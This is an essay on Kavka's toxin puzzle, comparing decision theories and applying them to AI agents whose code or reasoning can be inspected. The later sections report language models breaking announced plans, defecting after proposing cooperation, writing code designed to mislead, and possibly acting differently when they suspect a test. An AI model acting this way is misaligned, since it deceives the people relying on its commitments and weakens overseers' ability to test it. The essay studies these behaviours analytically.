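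An evidential reasoner might do better by not checking her account. Suppose she thinks that 90% of the people who drink have won the money, compared with 10% of those who don't. Before she looks, she values drinking at $890,000 and not drinking at $100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the transparent boxes. Similarly, the woman might avoid her bank's website all morning.

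But she probably remembers what she intended at midnight, and Kavka stipulates that she is certain the scanner is accurate. So even without looking at the result, she knows whether she won, and she would learn nothing new by drinking. The philosopher Ellery Eells used a similar point about self-knowledge to argue that even evidential theorists should take both of Newcomb's boxes.

If she foresees all this at midnight, and can't intend to do what she expects not to do, she wins nothing on either theory.

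### Deciding before midnight

A causal reasoner is willing to change herself in advance. If she could press a button at eleven o'clock that left her firmly disposed to drink, she would press it, because doing so would cause her to win and she would gain $990,000. At one in the morning she would refuse the same button, because by then it could only make her ill. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is unlikely to be correct if it advises people to stop following it as soon as possible. They acknowledge that some causal theorists accept this result, and Parfit's defence of the Self-interest Theory suggests why they might.

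In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so early enough. But he uses "commit" to mean what others call binding, which turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Like the couch with the time lock in Gauthier's example, binding would win the woman the money without showing that it is rational to choose to drink.

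Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal theorist can recommend drinking without any such device. He thinks the usual discussions confuse a decision with the act that carries it out. His diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, show the two separately.

If the woman decides in the afternoon, after the scan, her decision can affect only whether she drinks, so she should decide not to. If she decides before midnight, her decision affects both the scanner's reading and whether she drinks the next day, with no backward causation. Deciding to drink then brings her $1,000,000 and an illness, while deciding not to brings her neither. A causal theorist should therefore decide to drink.

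Spohn compares this with two stories about smoking. In the usual story, a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. If you have the desire, you may as well smoke. In his own story, the desire causes cancer directly, whether or not you smoke. You should therefore not have the desire, and so you should not smoke. Like that desire, the intention to drink the toxin has an effect whether or not you act on it, but this effect is good.

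Spohn's conclusion depends on what counts as being decided before midnight. For him, it includes refusing to reconsider and not even thinking that one might. Kavka's billionaire asks for less, since he tells the woman she is free to change her mind. If she stops to think in the afternoon, she faces a new decision that can affect only whether she gets ill, and Spohn's first diagram applies again. So Spohn has shown that a causal theorist would want to be firmly decided by midnight, but not that someone who reconsiders should drink.

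### Choosing what a procedure will output

Yudkowsky and Soares reject both standard theories. They propose that you should treat your decision as the output of a procedure, and ask which output would be best. Using *V* for how well things turn out, and E for its expected value, the three rules are:

- **Evidential:** choose the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | *a*), the value you would expect on learning that you do *a*.
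- **Causal:** choose the act with the highest E(*V* | do(*a*)). Here you imagine changing the act and whatever it causes, but nothing else.
- **Functional:** choose the act with the highest E(*V* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)), where F(*x*) is what your decision procedure outputs when you have observed *x*. Here you imagine changing the output and everything that depends on it, including other people's accurate models of how you decide.

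Functional theorists illustrate this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. It makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Likewise, a good predictor's model of you must give the same answer as you do. The gene in the smoking story doesn't model your decision, so functional theorists agree with causal theorists that you may smoke.

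Wei Dai proposed a related theory on the forum LessWrong in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code, memories and sensory data, and choosing what to output. People call his theory updateless because the algorithm chooses the best policy for all the situations it might face, and doesn't rule any out after seeing which one it is in. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

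Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* and Spohn's article among works with similar ideas, but functional decision theory's verdict on the toxin has to be derived from their other cases. For example, they would leave the $1,000 behind even when they could see the million. If the woman reasons in the same way, she asks in the afternoon what would have happened if her decision procedure had a different output. At midnight she was trying to work out what she would decide the next day. She could form the intention and win if the answer was that she would drink, but not otherwise. She prefers the history in which she wins, so she drinks.

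On this interpretation, the woman herself is the predictor in the toxin case. She models her own reasoning at midnight, and the scanner reads the result.

As Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, functional and evidential theorists agree about the original Newcomb's problem. They disagree about the toxin case because the agent can see her bank balance. Once she has seen it, an evidential reasoner treats the money as settled, but a functional reasoner still treats it as depending on how she decides.

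### How accurate must the scanner be?

Suppose the scanner has probability *p* of correctly telling whether the woman is someone who will drink. A policy of always drinking is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $10,000, because she gets ill whether or not she wins. A policy of never drinking is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, since she wins only if the scanner makes a mistake. Drinking is better when

*p* × $1,000,000 − $10,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000,

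which is true when *p* is greater than 0.505. The scanner needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

She could do slightly better by drinking only if the money arrives, as Gauthier's procedure also requires. If the scanner classifies this as an intention to drink, the policy is worth *p* × $990,000 and beats never drinking when *p* is above about 0.5025.

| Scanner accuracy | Always drinks | Drinks only if the money arrives | Never drinks |
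|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $490,000 | $495,000 | $500,000 |
| 50.5% | $495,000 | $499,950 | $495,000 |
| 60% | $590,000 | $594,000 | $400,000 |
| 99% | $980,000 | $980,100 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $990,000 | $0 |

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table. She would agree that an agent does better if, before the scan, he has a policy of drinking the toxin, but deny that this gives him a reason to drink it after the scan.

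### When the intention comes apart from the act

The calculation assumes that the scanner predicts whether she will drink. But Kavka's scanner detects an intention, and people sometimes sincerely intend things they never do. So we need both the chance that she wins if her procedure will lead her to drink and the chance that she wins if it won't. Drinking costs $10,000, which is 1% of the prize, so a policy of always drinking is better only if it raises her chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

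Suppose the scanner is perfect and everyone who would drink the toxin has the intention at midnight. If half of those who would not drink also have it, then not drinking is worth $500,000 and drinking is worth $990,000, so a functional decision theorist should still drink. She should not drink only if more than 99% of the people who won't drink can still form the intention. If she could be certain of forming it whatever she was going to do, her best policy would be to intend to drink and then not drink, for the full $1,000,000.

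Functional theorists therefore can't settle the puzzle without a theory of intention. If Mele is right that you can't intend to do something you are convinced you won't try to do, a woman who knows how she will decide can't intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it, so she should drink. If such an intention is possible but irrational, as Bratman's view allows, she may be able to win without drinking.

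The verdict also depends on why the scanner's reading correlates with later drinking. Suppose the scanner detects only a stubborn temperament, which makes people more likely to drink. Her decision procedure doesn't affect her temperament, so temperament plays the role of the gene in the smoking story. A functional reasoner would not drink, but an evidential reasoner might if she knew neither her temperament nor her bank balance.

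| Theory | Should she drink once she has the money? | What she ends up with | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | $0 | The standard view, as Spohn describes it |
| Evidential | No | $0 | Derived from the transparent boxes |
| Causal, with Spohn's early decision | Yes | $990,000 | Spohn's own verdict |
| Functional or updateless, if the intention depends on what she will do | Yes | $990,000 | Derived from the transparent boxes |
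| Functional or updateless, if she can form it regardless | No | $1,000,000 | Derived from the rule |

*The figures assume a perfect scanner. For the causal and evidential reasoners in the first two rows, they also assume that she can't intend to do what she expects not to do.*

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does better than their functional decision theory. They call a problem fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how she decides. It is unclear whether the billionaire's offer is fair in this sense. Two women who don't drink the toxin can end up $1,000,000 apart because only one of them intended to drink it. The offer is fair if forming an intention counts as something the agent does, or if the intention reflects what she will do. Otherwise, the success of functional decision theorists in fair problems is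 little guide to how they should respond to the billionaire.

### Is it pointless to drink for money you already have?

The obvious objection to drinking the toxin is that nothing the woman does in the afternoon can change her bank balance. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, says that changing it would take retrocausation, in which an effect comes before its cause, and asks why she should suffer needlessly.

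A functional theorist can reply that she doesn't believe in retrocausation either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no signal travels from the choice back to the prediction, just as none travels between the two calculators. They think you should act as you would have committed yourself to act, and that people who predictably do so get rich. Of those who would take the extra $1,000 from the transparent boxes, 99 out of 100 find the large box empty. They also think it would be strange if you had to hide the correct theory of rationality from your loved ones so that they wouldn't follow it and lose money.

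Parfit would not find this strange, since he thinks a correct theory can imply that you should become irrational by its own standard. A functional decision theorist would need a further argument that the most profitable procedure is also the right standard for judging each act.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a causal reasoner makes bad decisions because he considers impossible alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, for example, when he takes both boxes from a perfect predictor, he tells himself that he would have left empty-handed if he had taken only the opaque one. He is imagining that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

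This argument is much weaker against someone who pours the toxin away. She imagines having the money and not drinking, which requires no mistake by the scanner, only that she intended to drink at midnight and then changed her mind. The billionaire's rules expressly allow that. The functional reasoner, by contrast, has to imagine that the account is empty while seeing that the money is there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in the case of the transparent boxes, and admit that such conclusions are odd. They also concede that they have no satisfactory explanation of how to reason about a procedure giving an output that it could not in fact give.

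*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a more palatable explanation: verdicts of this kind come from something outside decision theory, such as cooperation with your past self. We then no longer have to imagine that the account is empty. But this explanation has the same weakness as McClennen's version of the idea, because the woman's midnight self loses nothing if she doesn't drink. It is easier to see why a traveller should cooperate with the driver, who saved his life and is still waiting for her $1,000.

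### Repeated offers

A causal theorist may have more reason to drink if she expects many such offers. In *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, Pittard considers this possibility because he thinks God may face a similar problem. On one explanation of evil, God lets bad choices cause harm so that people can be genuinely responsible for one another. But once someone has chosen badly, God seems to have no reason left to let the harm happen.

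In Pittard's version of the offer, the billionaire tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the woman gets no money but may drink the toxin. If it lands tails, she gets $1,000,000 as long as she *would* have drunk it after heads. With the usual figures, which treat drinking the toxin as equivalent to losing $10,000, a policy of drinking after heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000.

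If there is only one toss and it lands heads, she can't win anything, so causal and evidential theorists both say she should not drink. An updateless theorist would presumably tell her to drink anyway, since that was the best policy before the toss.

Now suppose there will be many more tosses. Her choice after the first heads is good evidence of how she would choose after later ones. An evidential theorist would therefore drink, because drinking would be evidence that she will receive millions later. Pittard thinks drinking might also help cause this. When a rational person acts on reflection, she endorses acting the same way in similar situations, and this endorsement may lead her to act that way later.

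On standard causal theory this isn't enough, because her act also has to make a difference. If drinking is rational, she will drink on later occasions whether or not she drinks now. Pittard rejects this requirement because of another example. Gavin and Hilda are in separate rooms, each with a button that gives whoever presses it a mild shock. If at least one of them presses, they both get $1,000,000. Each knows that the other is perfectly rational. It seems obvious that Gavin should press, even though, if pressing is rational, he can be certain that Hilda will press too and that his own press will make no difference.

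Causal theorists could answer that Gavin shouldn't be certain. If the shock is as bad as losing $100, and Hilda has a 99.99% chance of pressing, then his pressing has a 0.01% chance of saving the million. That chance is worth $100, so he has no reason to prefer one choice to the other. This answer avoids the contradiction, but it means rejecting the natural thought that he clearly ought to press.

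Even if Pittard is right, his argument works only if there are future tosses. He recognises that if God knew a choice was the last of its kind, no future benefit would justify letting the harm happen. Kavka's woman gets only one offer, so she has no future benefit to appeal to either.

### Adding intentions to the model

In the calculations so far, the intention just accompanies a policy. Van Hees and Roy ask how to represent intention within decision theory. They consider ideal agents, who can work out their best choice at every point in advance. For such agents, an intention is usually just a plan for what to do at each point they might reach. It can help them choose between equally good plans, but otherwise adds little.

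An ordinary decision tree no longer works when an intention has autonomous effects, meaning effects that don't come from the intended act. Van Hees and Roy use Bratman's example of two bombers. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and frighten the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the school next to it will also be destroyed. In Van Hees and Roy's simplified version, both face the same choice between bombing and not bombing, but Terror Bomber may be more likely to face prosecution for war crimes. The tree can't represent this difference because it gives each outcome a single value, however the agent reached it.

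They therefore add a branch in which the school is empty. In that case, Strategic Bomber would still drop his bombs but Terror Bomber would not, so their plans now differ. The value of an outcome can then depend on both what happened and the plan behind it.

The toxin case needs a further change, because the woman must choose whether to form the intention. Van Hees and Roy therefore make forming it a move in the tree, which produces the conflict they identify between the highest payoff and consistency. They do not resolve it, but a theorist who ranked only the consistent plans would arrive at McClennen's resolute choice.

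Wapner replaces the brain scan with a lie detector that may make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the chance that it recognises a lie, and its specificity is the chance that it recognises a true statement. The woman chooses what to intend and whether to tell the truth about it, which gives her four options. With his sample values of 80% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, and the usual figures for the offer, their expected values are:

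| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $890,000 | 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $790,000 |
| Intends not to drink | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000 |

In the model, the best strategy is to intend to drink and say so. Wapner thinks the mathematics is sound but the strategy is useless to a rational woman, because he agrees with Kavka that she can't honestly intend to drink. The best she can do is lie and hope the detector misses it, which is worth $200,000, or nothing if the detector is perfect. Someone who wrongly believed in retrocausation would have a much better chance of winning.

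Wapner thinks this failure shows that the best option in a model may be one that a rational person can't take. Anyone who models a mental state such as an intention or an emotion should therefore ask whether people can simply choose to be in it.

His model also subtracts the harm of the illness whenever she intends to drink, so it assumes that she will carry out her intention. If the detector is equally accurate for lies and true statements, his comparison gives the same 50.5% threshold as the earlier comparison of policies. A functional theorist could therefore say that the model works, and that the advice seems useless to Wapner only because he assumes that a rational person won't drink.

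To help explain why follow-through is needed, Wapner borrows a comparison that Viger, Hoefer and Viger use to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A golfer's follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who couldn't follow through couldn't swing properly either. The comparison supports the claim that the woman must expect to drink. It gives less support to the claim that she should drink, because a golfer's swing carries the club onwards in a fraction of a second, while she has all morning to change her mind.

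Wapner estimates that current lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time, well above the threshold. Someone could therefore test the offer on real people, though he knows of no such study.

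## What changes when AI agents' intentions can be read?

Kavka's billionaire has a brain scanner that never makes mistakes. No such device exists, but his offer is less fanciful if he makes it to an AI agent, because he can inspect the agent's code, run copies to see what they do, and translate some of its internal activity into text. Suppose he will pay the agent's owner $1,000,000 if, at midnight, the agent intends to run a digital toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would disable the agent for a day, costing the owner $10,000. The agent's only aim is to leave its owner as well off as possible.

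### Code, behaviour and intention

Reading the agent's code might show the billionaire what it would do in any situation. But a timer's code shows when the timer will switch off the lights, and few people would say that it intends to. He may not need to understand the code to predict the agent's behaviour. He could copy the agent, tell the copy that the money has arrived, and watch what it does.

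To detect an intention, the billionaire would have to find out whether the agent has now settled on running the toxin. What the agent has settled on can differ from what it will do, and not only because agents can change their minds. In Mele's example, Ted used to drink toxins in his sleep, so his friends could have predicted that he would drink even when he intended not to.

Running a copy also creates a problem, because the agent may not know whether it is the copy. If it thinks there is a probability *c* that it is in the test, then running the toxin has a probability *c* of causing the payment. The expected value is *c* × $1,000,000 − $10,000, if we count harm in the test as equally bad, and this is positive when *c* is above 1%. Even a causal decision theorist would then run the toxin, because it might cause the payment. Kavka's woman lacks this reason, because she knows that the scan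 is over. An agent that could tell the test from the real afternoon might run the toxin in the test and not run it later.

### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which defecting adds 1 to your payoff and subtracts 2 from the other player's, whatever the other player does.

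| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for them |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for them | 1 each |

Each player does better by defecting, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. The neighbours at harvest have much the same problem, except that one has to help first.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. I submit one that cooperates if your program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

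| Your program | What my program does | What you get |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of mine | Cooperates | 2 |
| One that always defects | Defects | 1 |
| One that always cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| A copy of mine with an extra comment | Defects | 1 |

You can't do better than submit an exact copy of my program, and if you submit one, I can't do better than keep mine. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. The same program had appeared in three earlier works, the first from 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). The program needs its own text for the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives each program access to its own code, but notes that a programmer could instead write a program that reproduces its own text.

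The last row of the table shows that exact matching is brittle. Adding a comment to a program doesn't change what it does, but it is enough to end the cooperation. If two companies independently wrote equivalent programs whose text differed at all, the programs would always defect against each other.

### Proofs and simulations

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposed programs that try to prove things about each other instead of comparing text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a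 program that defects against it.

It is not obvious what DupocBot does when it meets a copy of itself, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that they cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. Then DupocBot will find this proof and cooperate, so what the proof establishes is true.
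3. The proof system can itself establish step 2, namely that *if* the statement has such a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
5. So the proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

The argument depends on how the programs behave, so they can cooperate even if their texts differ.

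Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

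A program could also simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, neither simulation ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program should occasionally cooperate without running the simulation. If two such programs each do so 5% of the time, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average. The last program simulated cooperates, and each earlier one copies it. A program that always defects gets an expected 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against this program, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

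Reading unfamiliar code is harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player could make its program do anything without changing what the other observes, and neither player randomises, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. For example, if you have only seen how a program behaves in certain tests, its author could have made it defect everywhere else. So a scan can make cooperation possible only if it reveals something about what the agent will do. The billionaire doesn't need to know that, because he pays for the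 intention whether or not the agent drinks the toxin.

### Does readable code solve the puzzle?

Suppose the agent is a short program that its owner submits before midnight, and the billionaire pays if the code will run the toxin once the money has arrived. A program that will run it is worth $990,000 to the owner and one that won't is worth nothing, so she should submit the first. It runs the toxin the next afternoon without anyone having to make a second decision.

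Glass describes a game in which players submit written strategies and a language model applies them, and makes the point that the commitment is in the strategy itself. A player can't submit a cooperative strategy and then depart from it, because a strategy that departs from cooperation is a different text, and the other players' strategies would respond to it differently.

This wins the money, but I think it removes the puzzle instead of solving it. Submitting the program earns the million, so the owner has an ordinary reason to do it. Kavka asked about someone who will be free to decide again, but the owner is like the woman on Gauthier's couch, who makes one decision at night and can't interfere in the morning.

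The puzzle comes back if the program deliberates. Suppose its code makes it work out, each afternoon, what would then be best for its owner. Anyone who reads this code can tell that the program won't run the toxin, so the billionaire won't pay. Making the code readable doesn't help this agent form the intention, and only makes it easier to see that it has none. An agent that follows a policy-based theory would run the toxin and could use its code to show this in advance, but that doesn't settle whether its theory is right.

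The puzzle also comes back if the owner can replace the program at noon. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions code that people can modify after inspection as a difficulty for this kind of commitment. Once the money was in her account, the owner would have every reason to swap in a program that doesn't run the toxin. The billionaire would then have to scan the owner's intentions as well as the program.

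### What would it be for a model to intend?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of cause and effect, so that it can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no wish to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. If several outcomes must be guaranteed to make the other action just as good, the agent intends those in a smallest set that would do so.

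Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers only a single decision, and they distinguish this kind of intention from intention for the future, which is what the billionaire pays for. In an appendix, they say the definition captures commitment if the decision is a choice of policy, because the policy fixes what the agent will do later.

Suppose a scanner can detect which policy an agent has chosen in the toxin case. A policy of drinking the toxin once paid is worth $990,000, and a policy of never drinking it is worth $0. The agent therefore does better by choosing the policy of drinking, which is odd because drinking gains it nothing once it has been paid.

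- If the money were certain to arrive anyway, never running the toxin would be the better policy. So the agent intends to get the money.
- If the toxin were certain to run anyway, but the money still depended on the policy, the second policy would be worth −$10,000. That is no substitute for $990,000.
- If both were certain, the two policies would be equally good. But the money alone was enough to make the second policy at least as good, so the toxin is not in the smallest set.

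By this definition, the agent has committed itself to running the toxin but doesn't intend to run it, because running it is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. This fits Kavka's view that drinking is not a means to the money. But the agent has settled on running the toxin, which is what the billionaire wanted to know. We can use the definition to identify the aim with which an agent adopts a plan, but not to tell whether the plan includes an intention for the future.

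A model with separate decisions at midnight and in the afternoon might do better. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a causal framework for several agents and decisions. One standard it applies is subgame perfection, which requires the agents' choices to be best in every part of the game that could stand alone. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. But in the toxin case it amounts to separability, so it also rules out running the toxin. The framework can represent the puzzle, but a theorist who adopts this standard has already taken a side on whether running the toxin can be rational.

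Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. They make an outcome certain and see whether the agent changes what it does. They tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 this way. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

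Another of their examples shows why the test must be applied carefully. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

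An intention for the future also has to last until the time to act. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that early research on software agents treated commitment as persisting in one's own intentions, and that a promise is defective if the speaker can't carry it out. A language model with no memory between conversations can say that it will run the toxin tomorrow, but the plan won't carry over to tomorrow's conversation. If the model can leave itself a note, the note does part of what an intention does in a person. The billionaire would need to read the note and find out how the model responds to such notes.

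### Do language models keep to their plans?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare language models' stated plans with their later actions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six simple games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. When a model could gain by departing from its announcement without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would harm the group.

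This is weak evidence about intentions, because the researchers chose the announcements and told each model to maximise its own payoff. A model that ignored a plan someone else wrote for it might still follow a plan it made itself.

In the same group's next experiment, the models made their own plans. For *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five models play each game for ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game.

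| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when rewards depend on the least effort anyone makes | 96.7%, when diners split a bill equally |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing empties a lake | 98.6%, when a bar is fun only if most people stay away |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when rewards depend on the least effort anyone makes | 61.9%, when one player must bear a cost for the rest |

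In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already planned over 90% of the breaks in private. Someone who read the plans would have predicted the models' behaviour far better than someone who trusted the announcements. But in the game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the rest, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks, so it usually departed from its announcement after hearing what the others had said.

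The private plans are closer to intentions than the announcements are, but Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice. The researchers also showed each model its plan again just before it acted, which may have made it more likely to follow the plan. None of these games rewards a player for the plan itself. A model that planned to order the expensive dish still had the same reason to order it when the time came. To test for something like the toxin intention, an experimenter would have to reward the plan and then remove every reason to carry it out.

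Models' words can also mislead without any sign of a plan to deceive. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. A scanner that relied on the word "cooperate" would have misread the second exchange.

When models read an agent's code instead of its promises, they can predict fairly well whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that used chance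 were harder to predict.

The researchers then had a model write programs that could read their opponents' code. When told to use deception where it would help, the model wrote some programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. So readable code can still mislead, because its author may have written it with its readers in mind.

In Glass's experiment, players submitted short strategies in plain English. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of strategies and decided whether the first player would split 60 units with the second or keep them all. The most successful strategy shared with exactly those players who would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing. Two other models made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, so the result doesn't depend much on which model reads the strategies. The experiment measures how well a model can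 apply a written policy, and is little evidence of whether a model would keep to a policy of its own.

### How well can people read a model?

The billionaire would like to look inside the model rather than rely on what it writes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained it to translate its internal activity into readable text. Its researchers also report finding an internal workspace containing thoughts that don't appear in Claude's output. The company says its techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

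Kavka's scanner would have to detect whether the model has settled on running the toxin, but a translation might show only that the model is thinking about it. Philosophers still disagree about whether settling on running it requires seeing a reason to run it or expecting to run it, so it isn't clear what to look for in a translation.

Models may also become harder to read. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse as models improve.

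Running copies has limits too, because a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter a program from misbehaving only if it can't distinguish them from real use. An agent that is unsure whether it is being tested may also behave differently. By the earlier calculation, an agent that sees even a 1% chance that it is in the billionaire's test has a good reason to run the toxin. If it does, he learns how it acts when it suspects a test, but not what it would do if it were sure the money had arrived.

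### Readable threats

Readable agents would make Kavka's Special Deterrent Situations more common, because an enemy that can read the defender's program will detect any bluff. Only a program that would retaliate could then deter that enemy.

Such a program would also sometimes retaliate when it shouldn't. Suppose it has a 10% chance of mistaking some harmless event for an attack. In the earlier numerical example, where retaliating adds a loss of 100, the expected loss from a sincere threat would rise from 2 to about 12. This is still much better than the 50 expected without a threat, but most of the remaining loss would come from the defender's own program acting on false alarms that a human commander might have doubted.

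Most of the strategies in Glass's tournament contain a mild threat to take everything from players who behave badly. The threat is effective because a player gains about five times as much from being shared with as it gives up by sharing. But two of the strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, threatened each other. Cooperation coalition punishes anyone who shares with selfish players, and Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from a player who always shares. Each strategy requires what the other punishes, so neither could back down, although each could read exactly what the other would do. They took from each other and scored 4.1 from their encounter, when they could have scored 6.9 by sharing.

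### Hurrying to commit first

Readable commitments are also useful to agents who want more than their share. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units. If neither has made a commitment, they take 5 each. If one commits to demanding 7 and the other reads this before making its own commitment, the second agent will accept 3, since the alternative is nothing. If both commit to demanding 7 before reading each other's code, they both get nothing.

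Each agent would therefore like to commit itself before it reads the other's code, and may even prefer not to read it. If the other agent commits itself blindly with probability *p*, doing the same is worth 7(1 − *p*) on average, while waiting is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Committing blindly is better if *p* is below 40%. If both agents commit blindly with a probability of 40%, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Each then expects 4.2 instead of the 5 it would get if both waited, and there is a 16% chance that both get nothing.

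Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 and called it a commitment race. Software could make it worse, because an agent that can bind itself in a fraction of a second may do so before considering what others are likely to do.

Conditional commitments are one way to limit the damage. An agent could commit to splitting equally with anyone who will do the same, and to accepting a demand for 7 only 70% of the time. A greedy agent could then expect 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it would get by splitting equally, so it would have no reason to demand 7. If it does so anyway, the first agent still gets 3 most of the time. However, both agents must agree on what split is fair. If each thinks it deserves 6, they will punish each other for being greedy.

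Another proposal, from Tobias Baumann, is to give an agent a surrogate goal. The agent would respond to threats to do something harmless, such as deleting a worthless file, just as it would to threats against what its owner values. An extortionist who can read the agent could then threaten the file instead, and if he carried out the threat, the owner would lose nothing she cares about. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied a more general version, in which both sides let their agents play a less destructive game that leaves neither side worse off, however the original conflict would have gone.

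The surrogate goal works only if the extortionist believes that the agent would pay to protect the file. But once he has made the threat, the owner would be better off if the agent let him delete it. So she needs an agent that will still pay to protect a worthless file, and other people must be able to see this in advance. This puts her in much the same position as the woman with the vial.
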